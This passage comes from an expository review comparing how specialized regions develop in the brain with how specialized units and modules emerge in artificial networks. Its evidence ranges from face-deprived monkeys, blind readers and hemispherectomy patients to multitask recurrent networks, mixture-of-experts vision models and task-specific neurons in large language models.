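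Some connections change later. *Connectivity of the Human Number Form Area* reports that the word area's link to Broca's area emerges at about age six, when school usually starts, and strengthens until at least age 20. Its links to language areas in the temporal and parietal lobes did not change in this way. *Functional Connectivity Fingerprints of Emerging Reading Skill* found stronger connectivity with the emerging word area in beginning readers than in children who could not yet read. The late frontal link is hard to reconcile with the newborn scans, in which the future word area was already connected to frontal language regions. The studies used different methods, and a weak link at birth may become measurable in older children only after reading has strengthened it.

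According to *Inborn and experience-dependent models of categorical brain organization*, people born blind activate the same regions when they read Braille as sighted people do when they read print. Blind people read Braille by touch, so where reading happens in the brain probably depends on what those regions connect to as well as on what letters look like.

### Monkeys that never saw a face

Face recognition, unlike reading, is old enough for evolution to have prepared a brain region for it. Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, raised three macaques without letting them see a face. People wearing welders' masks fed and played with them every day, and a curtain hid the other monkeys, which the three could still hear and smell. The researchers then scanned these monkeys and normally raised ones as they looked at pictures.

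By about 200 days of age, the normally raised monkeys had four or five patches that responded more to faces than to objects. The face-deprived monkeys had weak, variable or no face selectivity there or elsewhere. To check whether the weak responses were consistent, the researchers removed the voxels that preferred objects and compared maps from repeated scans. The correlation between scans was 0.72 in the normally raised monkeys and 0.02 in the deprived ones.

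The deprivation did not damage the visual system as a whole. The deprived monkeys had regions for bodies and scenes in about the usual places, and their maps of the visual field were normal. Their regions for hands, which they saw every day, averaged 311 voxels, compared with 202 in the other monkeys. The hand regions were centered in their usual place, deep in a groove of the temporal lobe, so they had probably not taken over tissue that would otherwise have responded to faces.

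Arcaro and Livingstone attribute the location of face patches to maps of the visual field that are present at birth. Neurons that represent the center of gaze respond best to small, curved shapes, and neurons that represent the edges of the visual field respond best to large, straight ones. When a monkey looks directly at faces, their curved features repeatedly activate the same part of the map, and the neurons there gradually become selective for faces. Scenes fill the edges of the visual field, so they shape a different part of the map. On this account, neither the face region nor the scene region needs its own genetic template.

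The account requires monkeys to look at faces before they have face patches, and the normally raised monkeys did. The deprived monkeys looked at hands instead. However, *Face processing in animal models* reviews experiments in which other macaques raised without seeing faces still preferred to look at them. These findings conflict, but even an inborn preference for looking at faces would not require an inborn face region, because a crude attraction to face-like shapes would be enough to bring faces to the center of gaze.

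Studies of human infants cannot settle whether face selectivity is innate or learned. *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy* found a face-selective response near the adult face area in even the youngest infants scanned. Arcaro and Livingstone argue that early responses to films of faces may reflect motion and simple image features. In any case, a baby a few months old has already seen many faces.

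In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tried the same deprivation on an artificial network. They trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, after removing every picture that contained a face. The network showed no significant deficit in categorizing faces or telling them apart, and it still developed a module that favored faces, though a less selective one than normal training produces. Features learned from other objects evidently work fairly well for faces, so a network's preference for faces is weak evidence that training on faces produced it. The deprived monkeys' brains also responded to faces, but less than to hands or objects.

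### Category regions in people born blind

Van den Hurk, Van Baelen and Op de Beeck (2017), in *Development of visual category selectivity in ventral visual cortex*, played sounds related to faces, bodies, scenes and objects to 14 people born blind. They presented the same categories to 20 sighted people as both sounds and pictures. The layout of category responses on the underside of the temporal lobe was very similar in the two groups. Sounds produced weaker selectivity there than pictures did, but selectivity for sounds was stronger in blind people than in sighted people. The researchers concluded that the layout develops without visual experience.

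Mattioni, Rezk and colleagues (2020), in *Categorical representation from sound and sight in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex*, found a similar pattern with eight categories of sound, which the region encoded more reliably in people blind from an early age than in sighted people. In *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution*, people born blind learned to recognize cartoon faces from sounds that conveyed the faces' shape and color. After about 12 hours of training, their fusiform gyrus responded more to these sounds than to scrambled ones.

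These results can be reconciled with the deprivation experiment, in which researchers found that seeing faces is necessary, if the region needs some experience of a category and can get it through more than one sense. Blind people live among other people and know faces by touch and voices by ear. The monkeys could hear and smell other monkeys but otherwise had almost no contact with faces, and the researchers tested them only with pictures.

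Researchers disagree about how information from hearing and touch reaches the right part of visual cortex. *Category selectivity in human visual cortex* (2017) argues that each category region serves a wider network, such as one for navigation, social understanding or reading, and that the network's needs determine the region's preference. On that view, connections specific to one kind of content could exist from birth. Arcaro and Livingstone think general maps are enough, because the maps for vision, touch and hearing line up at birth. A signal about fine detail from the fingertips can therefore reach the tissue that handles fine detail from the eyes.

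Op de Beeck, Pillet and Ritchie argue in *Factors determining where category-selective areas emerge in visual cortex* that a new category region forms where tissue already prefers some property of the stimulus and where its position in the brain suits the task. This fits the word area, which prefers fine detail and connects to language areas.

### Childhood with one hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one hemisphere of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy. In most adults, the left hemisphere is more important for reading and the right for recognizing faces. In 2022, Michael Granovetter, Marlene Behrmann and colleagues tested people who had this surgery in childhood. These patients averaged more than 80% correct on both word and face recognition. They did significantly worse than people with two hemispheres, but their scores did not depend on which hemisphere remained. If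 specialization followed a fixed plan, they would be expected to lose one ability or the other.

Language can also develop in the right hemisphere if a child loses the left one early, but adults who lose it usually have severe and lasting language problems. Some of the children's reorganization may have happened before surgery, because years of seizures on one side could already have pushed functions to the other. Even so, such results could arise if the genome gives both hemispheres similar maps and connections and leaves the content to experience, but not if it assigns words and faces to particular tissue.

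These cases support an inborn layout that guides learning rather than inborn regions for each category, but they come mainly from visual cortex. Arcaro and Livingstone extend the argument to language, which is more speculative because nobody can raise children without language to test it. The origin of the MD network is even harder to test, since it would be difficult to raise an animal that never meets a demanding task.

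### Energy and wiring

Learning alone does not explain why one kind of content is concentrated in one region. One explanation is that specialized neurons use less energy, which matters because the brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025) worked out when specialization saves energy in networks whose units, like neurons, cannot have negative firing rates.

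A small example shows the logic. Two neurons have to represent two quantities, $x$ and $y$, each between 0 and 1. With separate coding, one neuron fires at rate $x$ and the other at rate $y$. With mixed coding, they fire at

$$r_1 = \frac{x + y - a}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{x - y + b}{\sqrt{2}},$$

where $a$ is as large, and $b$ as small, as possible without either rate falling below zero. The $\sqrt{2}$ keeps the two codes equally easy to read. Let the energy cost be the average of the squared firing rates, added over both neurons.

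| Combinations of $x$ and $y$ that occur equally often | Cost of separate coding | Cost of mixed coding |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| (0, 0.5), (1, 0.5), (0.5, 0), (0.5, 1) | 0.75 | 0.5 |

In the top row, both quantities can be at their extremes together, so mixed neurons need a high baseline to stay above zero. In the bottom row, one quantity is always at its midpoint when the other is extreme, so the baseline can be lower and mixed coding uses less energy than separate coding. This difference comes from which combinations can occur, not from correlation, since the quantities are uncorrelated in both rows. If the matching pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) in the top row became more common, the quantities would be correlated, but the energy would still be 1.0 for separate coding and 1.5 for mixed coding.

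Dorrell and colleagues confirmed predictions of the theory in trained nonlinear networks. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, report that a related penalty, based on neural noise that grows with the firing rate, also produces modules. For an artificial network, the energy explanation predicts specialized units when training penalizes activity and the data contain the right combinations. It does not predict the specialized parts that some large language models develop, because their training includes no energy penalty.

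Connections also take up space and energy. Connecting 1,000 neurons all to one another takes about a million connections. If the work divides cleanly into ten groups of 100, each group needs about 10,000 connections, for a total of 100,000. Each group also occupies a tenth of the area, so its connections are on average about a third as long. The total length of wiring falls to about 3% of the original. The reduction is smaller if the groups need to exchange a lot of information, and it disappears if every task needs every neuron.

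Johnston and Fusi, in *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, note that theorists have traditionally explained brain regions by limits on connections and the geometry of the cortical sheet. Most artificial networks have no geometry, so their connections have no length, and the wiring explanation predicts no clusters unless an engineer gives units positions and penalizes long connections. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built small networks out of separate modules and found that the modules did not in general take on different functions, but did when resources were scarce and the input contained features that could be handled separately.

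### Interference

Two tasks that share a representation interfere with each other when a person does them at once, so the brain benefits from separating tasks that people often do together. The same explanation predicts that the street-scene network, which simultaneously names objects and estimates distances from one photograph, will separate its tasks more than a network that receives one instruction at a time.

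Interference can also arise during learning. Suppose that two tasks share a single weight $w$. Task A works best with $w = 1$ and task B with $w = -1$, so their losses are

$$L_A = (w - 1)^2, \qquad L_B = (w + 1)^2.$$

If training on A finishes before training on B begins, $w$ moves to 1 and then to −1. B's loss is then 0, but A's is 4, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. If training mixes the two tasks, $w$ settles at 0 and each loss is 1. Giving each task its own weight brings both losses to 0. If both tasks work best with the same weight, sharing it doesn't raise either loss, whether training is sequential or mixed. This explanation therefore predicts separation between conflicting tasks rather than between all different ones.

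People learn many things in sequence, so they face more of this interference than a network trained on shuffled data. But learning task B alone does not push a network to use a separate weight for it, because B's loss does not depend on performance on task A. A brain would need another mechanism to protect old connections or direct new learning elsewhere. Training on both tasks together does favor separate weights, because both losses count at every step. A network trained this way might therefore separate conflicting tasks more readily than one trained on them in turn, even though sequential training causes more interference.

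Whether specialization emerges also depends on the input. Johnston and Fusi (2026), in *When and why modular representations emerge*, trained networks on complex tasks, including some in which the right answer depends on context. Groups of specialized units emerged only when the input was low-dimensional, and they did not require anatomical limits. This fits the earlier example of mixed selectivity, because a network whose input already mixes its variables has less need for a separate group for each context. An engineer who trains two networks on the same tasks with different input formats may find modules in only one of them.

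### Modules without a reason to specialize

All of these explanations assume that specialization helps in some way. *Global modules robustly emerge from local interactions and smooth gradients* (Khona, Chandra and Fiete, 2025) shows how sharply bounded modules can form even if neither genes nor training specifies the boundaries. The paper models grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. Grid cells come in modules, and the spacing jumps from one module to the next, although many cell properties change smoothly along the tissue.

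In the model, each neuron interacts only with nearby ones. One interaction gradually widens along the tissue and, on its own, produces a spacing that also changes gradually. A second interaction has a fixed width and favors only certain spacings. At each location, the graded interaction selects the most suitable of these. As a result, the spacing stays constant over a stretch of tissue and then jumps to the next permitted value. Khona and colleagues call this *peak selection*.

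The permitted spacings are close to a fixed length divided by whole numbers, which gives a precise prediction. In one animal, the measured spacings were 98.4, 65.0, 48.4 and 38.8 centimeters.

| Neighboring modules | Measured ratio | Predicted ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 98.4 and 65.0 cm | 1.514 | 3/2 = 1.5 |
| 65.0 and 48.4 cm | 1.343 | 4/3 ≈ 1.333 |
| 48.4 and 38.8 cm | 1.247 | 5/4 = 1.25 |

The researchers chose the prediction's one adjustable number to fit the data, so the agreement is slightly less impressive than it looks. The model also keeps the same number of modules when the tissue grows, and silencing one module leaves the others working. According to MIT News' *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems*, Khona expects that there may be no abrupt change in any gene or cell property where one module ends and the next begins.

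Peak selection is an attractive explanation of how a small genome could produce discrete regions, because the genome would need to set only a few gradients. The model does not establish that face or language regions form this way, because its connections are fixed in advance rather than learned, and its modules all do the same job at different scales. It explains how borders between regions can form, while the explanations based on energy, wiring and interference concern why those borders would be useful. A standard artificial network has no sheet of tissue with gradients across it, so it probably would not form modules by peak selection.

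### Differences that affect the comparison

A trained network and a brain can develop specialized parts for different reasons. Billions of human brains share nearly the same genetic plan, so they are closer to many training runs of one design than to billions of separate designs. They therefore provide fewer independent examples of specialization than their number suggests.

| | Human brain | Typical artificial network |
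|---|---|---|
| Outer process | evolution, followed by a lifetime of learning | engineers' choice of a design, followed by gradient descent |
| What it adjusts | evolution adjusts genomes that guide growth; learning adjusts connections | gradient descent adjusts the weights directly |
| Order of tasks | mostly one after another, with familiar tasks recurring | usually shuffled together |
| Spatial layout | neurons have positions, and long connections cost more | units usually have no positions, and all connections cost the same |
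| Energy cost | limits brain size and activity | costs the owner money but is usually absent from the loss |
| Independent examples | one evolutionary lineage | as many runs as engineers can afford, often with similar designs and data |

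## Vision and recurrent networks trained on several tasks

Unlike a child, a neural network can be trained only on faces or only on objects. *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (Dobs, Martinez and colleagues, 2022) compares two convolutional networks, one trained to tell people apart by their faces and the other to sort pictures into object categories. Each layer of a convolutional network consists of filters, small pattern detectors that the network applies at every position in an image. When the researchers tested the features each network had learned on the other network's task, both networks did poorly.

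Another network learned both tasks together, with every filter available to both. It did about as well on each task as the network trained on that task alone. To see how it did this, the researchers disabled filters and measured how much the loss rose for each task. They used the results to rank the filters in each layer, once by importance for faces and once by importance for objects. They then disabled the top 20% of one ranking and retested the network on both tasks.

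In the early layers, which detect simple features such as edges, removing either set of filters impaired both tasks. In the later layers, removing the face filters mainly impaired face recognition, and removing the object filters mainly impaired object recognition. This is a double dissociation like the ones researchers look for in patients, and it appeared in a network that its designers had not divided by task. Removing the most important face filters was bound to impair face recognition, so the informative result is how little it affected object recognition. Removing many filters at once also makes it less likely that the remaining ones compensate for the loss.

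When Dobs and colleagues trained networks on other visual categories, such as food and cars, the processing of these categories also separated from general object recognition, but to varying degrees and less strongly than for faces. The researchers conjecture that the brain also divides its visual work because separate systems solve the combined problem well. The experiment shows that this reason is sufficient to produce separation in a network, but not that it explains separation in the brain, where wiring length and energy also matter.

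### Faces in networks that learned objects

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks* that a network trained only on objects has less trouble with faces than we would expect if the two tasks needed different features. They took five networks that had already learned to recognize objects and retrained only the last layer of each to tell faces from objects. All five reached more than 97% accuracy on new images.

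The researchers then tested the networks for two effects that psychologists associate with face perception. One is pareidolia, or seeing a face in something that has none, such as food arranged on a plate. The networks classified 13% to 20% of pareidolia images as faces, compared with 5% to 7% of ordinary objects. The other is the inversion effect. Turning faces upside down lowered the networks' accuracy by 5 to 8 percentage points, while turning objects upside down did not lower accuracy in any of the five networks.

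These effects resemble the human ones only loosely. People have trouble identifying whose face they see when it is upside down, but the networks only had to decide whether the picture showed a face at all. The networks may also have seen faces in their earlier training. Zhao and colleagues rely on the blurring of human faces in ImageNet, the standard collection of object photographs, but its curators blurred them in 2021, and the standard weights for several of these networks are older. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, also note that the images used for object training contain faces. In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues started from a different image collection and removed the animals. The effects persisted, so animal faces at least do not explain them.

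In a third experiment, the researchers retrained the last layer to identify 1,000 people and concluded that identity recognition can also emerge from object training. This is compatible with the finding of Dobs and colleagues, because features learned from objects can be useful for recognizing faces but much worse than features learned from faces.

Zhao and colleagues also looked for specialized units just before the last layer. The activity of 10% to 20% of the units there was linked to correct face categorization, and that of 20% to 30% to correct object categorization. About 5% would pass their statistical threshold by chance, and they did not disable these units to test whether the network needed them. Xu and colleagues found face-selective units in a network that had never seen a face, and *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports them in networks with random weights.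 The ablations are therefore better evidence of specialization than selectivity is.

Training on both face identification and object categorization seems to affect how a network processes pareidolia images, which show objects that look like faces. Gupta and Dobs trained networks on various combinations of identifying faces, detecting faces, categorizing objects and detecting objects, and compared their internal representations with recordings of human brain activity. Networks trained to categorize objects matched the human responses to pareidolia images better than networks that were not. Only the network trained on both face identification and object categorization relied on face-like features such as eyes when it classified a pareidolia image as a face.

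### When skill with faces goes with skill with objects

If faces and objects competed for the same units, people who are good at one might be expected to be worse at the other. In fact, scores on a standard face memory test and a similar test with cars are nearly unrelated, sharing about 14% of their variance. Isabel Gauthier and colleagues proposed in 2014 that this is because most people have little experience with cars. On their account, a single visual ability $v$ appears in performance only through experience $E$ with a category:

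$$\text{performance} \propto v \cdot E$$

Almost everyone has a lot of experience with faces, so face scores reflect $v$ fairly directly. Scores for cars or butterflies should reflect $v$ only in people who know those categories well. Gauthier and colleagues tested 256 people on faces and eight other categories and divided them into six groups by experience. The variance shared between face and object scores rose from almost nothing in the least experienced group to 59% in the most experienced.

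Wang, Gauthier and Cottrell (2016), in *Are Face and Object Recognition Independent?*, built a small network for each participant in a study of face and object recognition to explain why the two abilities can share a resource without competing for it. A participant's face score set the number of hidden units in the network, and their reported experience set how many different examples it saw. Every network learned to distinguish ten people before it learned to distinguish ten butterfly species, ten car models and ten kinds of leaf. As in the human data, the networks' accuracy on faces and on objects became more closely related as experience grew.

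Learning to tell faces apart spreads similar images further apart in the network's internal representation, which also helps to separate similar cars or leaves. The hidden units used for faces therefore help with the other categories instead of competing with them. When the networks only had to label an image as a butterfly, car or leaf, the relation between face and object accuracy did not get stronger with experience.

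That last result helps to reconcile the model with the double dissociation. Dobs and colleagues used an object task that assigned pictures to categories and a face task that told apart members of one category. In the model of Wang and colleagues, faces and objects share the most when both tasks require fine distinctions. However, this model has only one layer of learned features and 40 individuals to recognize, so it is a weak guide to how much a large network would share.

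### Twenty tasks in one recurrent network

A convolutional network processes each image in a single pass, so it cannot do tasks that require remembering a stimulus or waiting for a signal. A recurrent network can, because it feeds its units' activity back into itself. In 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang, Xiao-Jing Wang and colleagues at New York University trained recurrent networks with 256 units on 20 tasks, many of them based on experiments with monkeys. According to the Simons Foundation's *Multitasking Neural Networks Balance Specialization With Flexibility* (2019), the group wanted to understand why the brain has multiple areas, and Yang suspected that doing many tasks requires specialization.

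The tasks belong to five families.

| Family | What the network has to do |
|---|---|
| Go | respond in the direction of a stimulus |
| Anti | respond in the opposite direction |
| Decision | respond toward the stronger of two stimuli |
| Delayed decision | do the same when a delay separates the stimuli |
| Matching | respond depending on whether two stimuli, or their categories, match |

The network receives two types of stimuli, comparable to motion and color, and a signal to wait or respond. It also receives one of 20 rule inputs, which indicates the current task throughout the trial. The researchers mixed all 20 tasks during training.

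To see which units served which tasks, they computed each unit's *task variance*, the variance of its response across the different stimuli in a task. A unit that responds differently to different directions has a high task variance, and a unit that ignores the stimulus has a task variance of zero. Units with similar profiles across the 20 tasks formed about 15 clusters. To compare a unit's part in two tasks, the researchers used an index that they call fractional task variance:

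$$\text{FTV}(A, B) = \frac{\text{TV}(A) - \text{TV}(B)}{\text{TV}(A) + \text{TV}(B)}$$

If a unit's task variance is 0.09 in task A and 0.01 in task B, the index is 0.8, so the unit mainly serves A. An index near −1 means that it mainly serves B, and 0 means that it takes part equally in both. Plotting the index for all units shows how much two tasks rely on the same units. For an anti task and a simple decision task, most units had an index near 1 or −1. For a simple decision task and its delayed version, no units served only the simple task, so the units it used were a subset of those used for the delayed one.

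Ablation confirmed that the clusters affected performance. Disabling one impaired the anti tasks. Two others were each specialized for decisions about one type of stimulus, and a fourth served both immediate and delayed decisions. The clusters therefore corresponded more to processes shared by several tasks than to single tasks.

Two of the tasks show how such clusters work together. In both, the network receives two stimuli, each with a motion and a color component, and must make a decision based on motion in one task and color in the other. Training produced a motion group, a color group and a common group. Disabling the motion or color group ruined only the corresponding task, but disabling the common group impaired every decision task. The motion and color groups both sent their output to the common group and inhibited each other. The rule input for each task also suppressed the group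 for the other.

The network could also do a task when given a combination of the instructions for other tasks. The researchers took the rule input for responding in the opposite direction, added the one for a delayed response and subtracted the one for an immediate response. The network then responded in the opposite direction after a delay, as it did when given the usual instruction for that task. This method failed for the matching tasks, so the network had learned only some of the relations between tasks.

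### Clusters that ablation can miss

Yang and colleagues trained 256 versions of the network with different designs, and the number of clusters ranged from 2 to 30. The activation function, which converts a unit's total input into its output, affected this number most. More than 80% of the networks whose units had no upper limit on their activity formed more than five clusters. About 80% of the networks whose units leveled off at a maximum formed only two, the fewest the method allowed. The researchers could not explain the difference.

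Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, concluded that networks whose units can also take negative values do contain clusters, but that no cluster corresponds to a particular set of units. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that task A depends on a quantity $x$ and task B on a quantity $y$, each with a variance of 1 in its own task and a value of zero in the other. In one network, unit 1 carries $x$ and unit 2 carries $y$. In another, the units carry

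$$u_1 = \frac{x + y}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{x - y}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The two tasks in the second network use separate directions of activity, since $(u_1 + u_2)/\sqrt{2}$ recovers $x$ exactly and $(u_1 - u_2)/\sqrt{2}$ recovers $y$. The index doesn't detect this separation because both units have a variance of 0.5 in each task, which gives them an index of 0. Disabling either unit damages both tasks, even though the tasks' computations don't interfere with each other, so an engineer who only ablates units would wrongly conclude that the tasks share everything.

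Driscoll and colleagues argue that the separate directions line up with single units when activity cannot be negative and training penalizes activity. Dorrell and colleagues make a similar argument about energy: a unit that cannot go below zero needs extra baseline activity to carry a mixture, and that activity uses energy. This may not be the whole explanation, because one of the activation functions that Yang and colleagues tested never goes negative but levels off at a maximum, and most networks that used it formed very few clusters.

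### Reusing a piece of dynamics

Driscoll and colleagues also asked what the clusters compute. They studied the *fixed points* of their recurrent networks, which are patterns of activity that stay the same as long as the input does. For example, a network that has to store a direction can develop a ring of fixed points, one for each direction, called a ring attractor. The stimulus pushes the activity toward one point on the ring, where it stays after the stimulus disappears. Driscoll and colleagues call a reusable structure of this kind a *dynamical motif*.

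To test whether two tasks use the same motif, they gradually changed the network's input from the one for task A to the one for task B:

$$u = (1 - \alpha)\,u_A + \alpha\,u_B, \qquad \alpha = 0,\ 0.05,\ \dots,\ 1$$

If a fixed point moves smoothly as $\alpha$ rises, the researchers treat it as one structure that both tasks use. If it jumps to a distant place or changes from stable to unstable, they treat the tasks as using different structures.

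One network learned to remember a direction and respond either toward it or away from it. Its activity for the two tasks separated while the stimulus was present. Afterward, both tasks used the same ring of activity states, which also served the response. While the network waited, the ring was oriented so that it had no effect on the output. When the signal to respond came, the ring rotated so that it could affect the output through the output connections.

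With 15 tasks, the pattern was similar. Tasks that required remembering a direction shared a ring. Two tasks that required remembering only a category shared a pair of fixed points, one per category, which did not store the exact direction. But a task that required an immediate response toward the stimulus had nothing in common, during the stimulus, with one that required a delayed response away from it. A few tasks, including some matching tasks, used their own motifs. The researchers caution that a different path between the inputs might reveal sharing that their test missed.

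The motifs explain why ablation has selective effects. Disabling one cluster disrupted only tasks with a delayed response, because that cluster rotated the ring into a position where the output could read it. In the same tasks, the fixed points during the stimulus hardly changed. A lesion to a cluster thus removes one step shared by several tasks. The 15 tasks have since been used to test methods of analyzing neural dynamics, and the *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* includes them because of these shared structures.

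### What the experts in a vision model respond to

In a *mixture-of-experts* network, the engineer builds in advance several subnetworks, called experts, but does not choose what each one does. A small part of the network, the gate, sends each input to a few of the experts. Researchers usually judge what an expert does from the inputs the gate sends it, and studies of vision models have reported experts for animals or plants on this basis.

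In *Beyond Routing*, Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026) tested whether this is a good guide. They trained networks with 4, 8 or 16 experts and a gate that sent each image to two of them. The networks received no category labels and learned to recognize two altered versions of a photograph as the same picture. On a test set with ten categories, the gate seemed to sort images by category, with each expert receiving mostly animals or mostly inanimate things.

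The researchers then bypassed the gate and sent every image to every expert. They used photographs of 1,854 kinds of objects, described on 66 dimensions, such as "metallic" or "animal-related", based on people's judgments. For the network with four experts, the table shows which dimension best predicted what the gate sent to each expert and which best predicted how strongly that expert responded.

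| Expert | What the gate sends | What the expert responds to most |
|---|---|---|
| A | things for the house | electronics |
| B | animals | fine-grained patterns |
| C | things for the house | vehicles and movement |
| D | animals | animals |

One expert that seemed to prefer deer actually preferred grainy textures, which the deer photographs happened to contain. All 66 dimensions together explained 42% to 54% of the variation in the gate's preferences but only 13% to 20% in the experts' responses. The experts were also about equally good at telling categories apart, including categories that the gate mostly sent to other experts.

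The experts therefore mostly do not specialize by category, with one broad exception. Across ten networks with different random starting weights, the experts fell into two groups. One group preferred living things and irregular textures, and the other preferred artificial things with regular shapes. Tangtartharakul and Storrs suggest that this is because the difference between living and nonliving things is the largest source of variation in natural images. The human visual cortex has a similar division.

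The networks were small, with about 46 million weights, and learned from 100,000 low-resolution images. The training procedure pushed the gate to use all the experts about equally, so some division of work among them was inevitable. Each network had only one task, so its experts divided up kinds of images rather than abilities. The results may not hold for the much larger mixture-of-experts models that companies deploy.

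### Similarity, capacity and order

Similarity in the computations that the tasks require explains most of these results. Tasks that need the same intermediate result, such as a remembered direction, use the same units or the same ring. Recognizing faces and categorizing objects need different features, so the network separates them in its later layers. Yang's network used separate groups of units to decide about motion and color, even though the two tasks had identical stimuli and responses, because each task required ignoring the information needed for the other.

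Capacity seems to matter less than one might expect. Driscoll and colleagues thought networks might share motifs because they were small, so they trained networks nearly ten times larger and removed the noise. These networks still shared motifs. Gradient descent evidently reuses a structure that already works even when there is room for a second copy. Limited capacity could still encourage specialization, as it did in the small modular networks of Béna and Goodman. In the vision experts, limited capacity and specialization are hard to separate, because each expert was made smaller as more were added, to keep the total size constant.

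Training a network on tasks in sequence rather than together can change how it divides its units among them. Yang and colleagues trained one network on all the tasks together and another on the same tasks one after another. For the second, they used a continual-learning method that limits changes to the weights earlier tasks depend on, because without it, learning a new task tended to erase old ones. In the network trained on all the tasks together, the motion and color decisions each had their own group of units and also shared a third group. In the network trained in sequence, most units took part in both decisions.

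Recordings from the frontal cortex of monkeys that had learned similar motion and color tasks looked more like the sequential network. Yang and colleagues suggest that evolution and early development produce specialized circuits for computations that many behaviors share, while adults must fit new tasks into existing circuits without losing old skills. This plausibly explains mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex, but the comparison is based on one pair of tasks. Wang and colleagues also trained their model on faces before objects, which may have helped it reuse face features for later categories.

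### No part that responds to difficulty

A counterpart to the MD network would be a group of units that become more active as many different tasks get harder and whose removal impairs those tasks. None of these studies found such a group, but none looked for one by comparing easy and hard versions of the tasks. Task variance would be a poor measure for finding these units, because a unit that became equally active for every stimulus in a hard task would have a task variance of zero and so appear to have no part in the task.

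The closest candidate for a general system is the common decision group in Yang's network, which every decision task needs. But it serves one kind of computation, and the anti tasks use largely different units. The motion and color groups behave somewhat as the routing account of the MD network proposes, since a representation of the current task determines which pathway is open. However, the experimenter supplies that representation as a rule input throughout the trial, so the network never has to infer the task or hold it in memory. *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation* describes a recurrent network with a separate signal that can reconfigure its dynamics for different tasks. This is closer to a control system, but the designers built it in, so it does not show that training would produce one.

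The vision networks have even less use for a part that responds to difficulty, because the amount of computation they do doesn't depend on it. A convolutional network does the same amount for a clear photograph as for a blurred one, and the gate in the mixture-of-experts networks chose two experts for every image. Some units in these networks may still respond to ambiguity.

The researchers also examined the networks only after training them extensively on all of their tasks. In people, activity in control regions usually falls with that much practice, so a similar system may be hard to find in a fully trained network. A better test would give a recurrent network easy and hard versions of tasks from every family, including tasks it has only begun to learn. Researchers could then find the units or directions of activity that increase from the easy version to the hard one in every family, and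 disable them. If this impaired new tasks in all five families but left well-practiced ones mostly intact, the recurrent network would have something like an MD network.

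## Language and reasoning circuits in large language models

A large language model trains on a single task, predicting the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous collection of text. But predicting well requires many abilities. The next word of a detective novel can depend on grammar, on a character's motives, and on whether a bullet could have come through the window. Training therefore involves many tasks at once, and engineers usually do not assign them to particular parts of the network.

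In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026) tested whether models divide these tasks among their neurons anyway, and whether the division resembles the one in the human brain.

### Finding the neurons behind each task

The study uses 46 tasks in four domains, each domain matched to a brain network. Each task consists of many pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers.

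| Domain | Tasks | Brain network | Example pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | language network | "The actresses" takes "stand"; "The actress" takes "stands" |
| Formal reasoning | 20 (9 arithmetic, 4 logic, 7 code and algorithms) | MD network | 132 − 129 = 3; 130 − 129 = 1 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | areas for intuitive physics | a hollow rubber duck floats; a heavy iron chain sinks |
| Social reasoning | 9 | theory-of-mind network | Ali won and feels joyful; Ali lost and feels sad |

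The researchers tested six openly available models from four families, with 24 to 123 billion weights. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. For each model and task, the researchers used only the pairs in which the model got both problems right, and they dropped the task for that model if it did so in less than 60% of pairs. Guessing would get both right in 25% of pairs.

A neuron here is a unit in the feed-forward part of a layer, the part that processes each token separately. Each model has between 1.3 and 2.5 million of them. Testing them one by one would take too long, so the researchers estimated the importance of every neuron at once:

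$$\text{score}_i = (z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{altered}}) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}$$

Here $z_i$ is the neuron's activity on each version of the problem, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how strongly the model's output favors the right answer over the wrong one. The derivative shows how much $\mathcal{L}$ changes when the neuron's activity changes slightly.

Suppose the model has to continue "The keys on the table" with "are", and the altered version begins "The key on the table". The table shows three imaginary neurons.

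| Neuron | Activity for "keys" | Activity for "key" | Effect on the choice per unit of activity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Neuron A detects the plural and influences the verb. Neuron B detects the plural, but nothing downstream uses its signal. Neuron C influences the verb but responds equally to the singular and plural versions, so it gets the same score as B.

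### Four groups of neurons

For each task, Han and colleagues kept the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The average overlap was 12.9% for pairs of tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for pairs in different domains.

In a model with 2 million neurons, each list has 2,000. An overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks share about 460 neurons, and an overlap of 3.0% means about 120. Two random lists would share about two neurons. Tasks in the same domain share roughly four times as many neurons as tasks in different domains, but even an arithmetic task and a social one share far more than expected by chance. Some of the shared neurons may perform steps that any question requires, such as picking one of the given answers.

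When a program sorted the tasks into four groups by overlap alone, the groups matched the four domains closely, with an agreement score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Neurons for all four domains lay mostly in the same middle and late layers, and only language neurons were also common in the early layers. This is consistent with the model processing the problem's text first and reasoning about it later.

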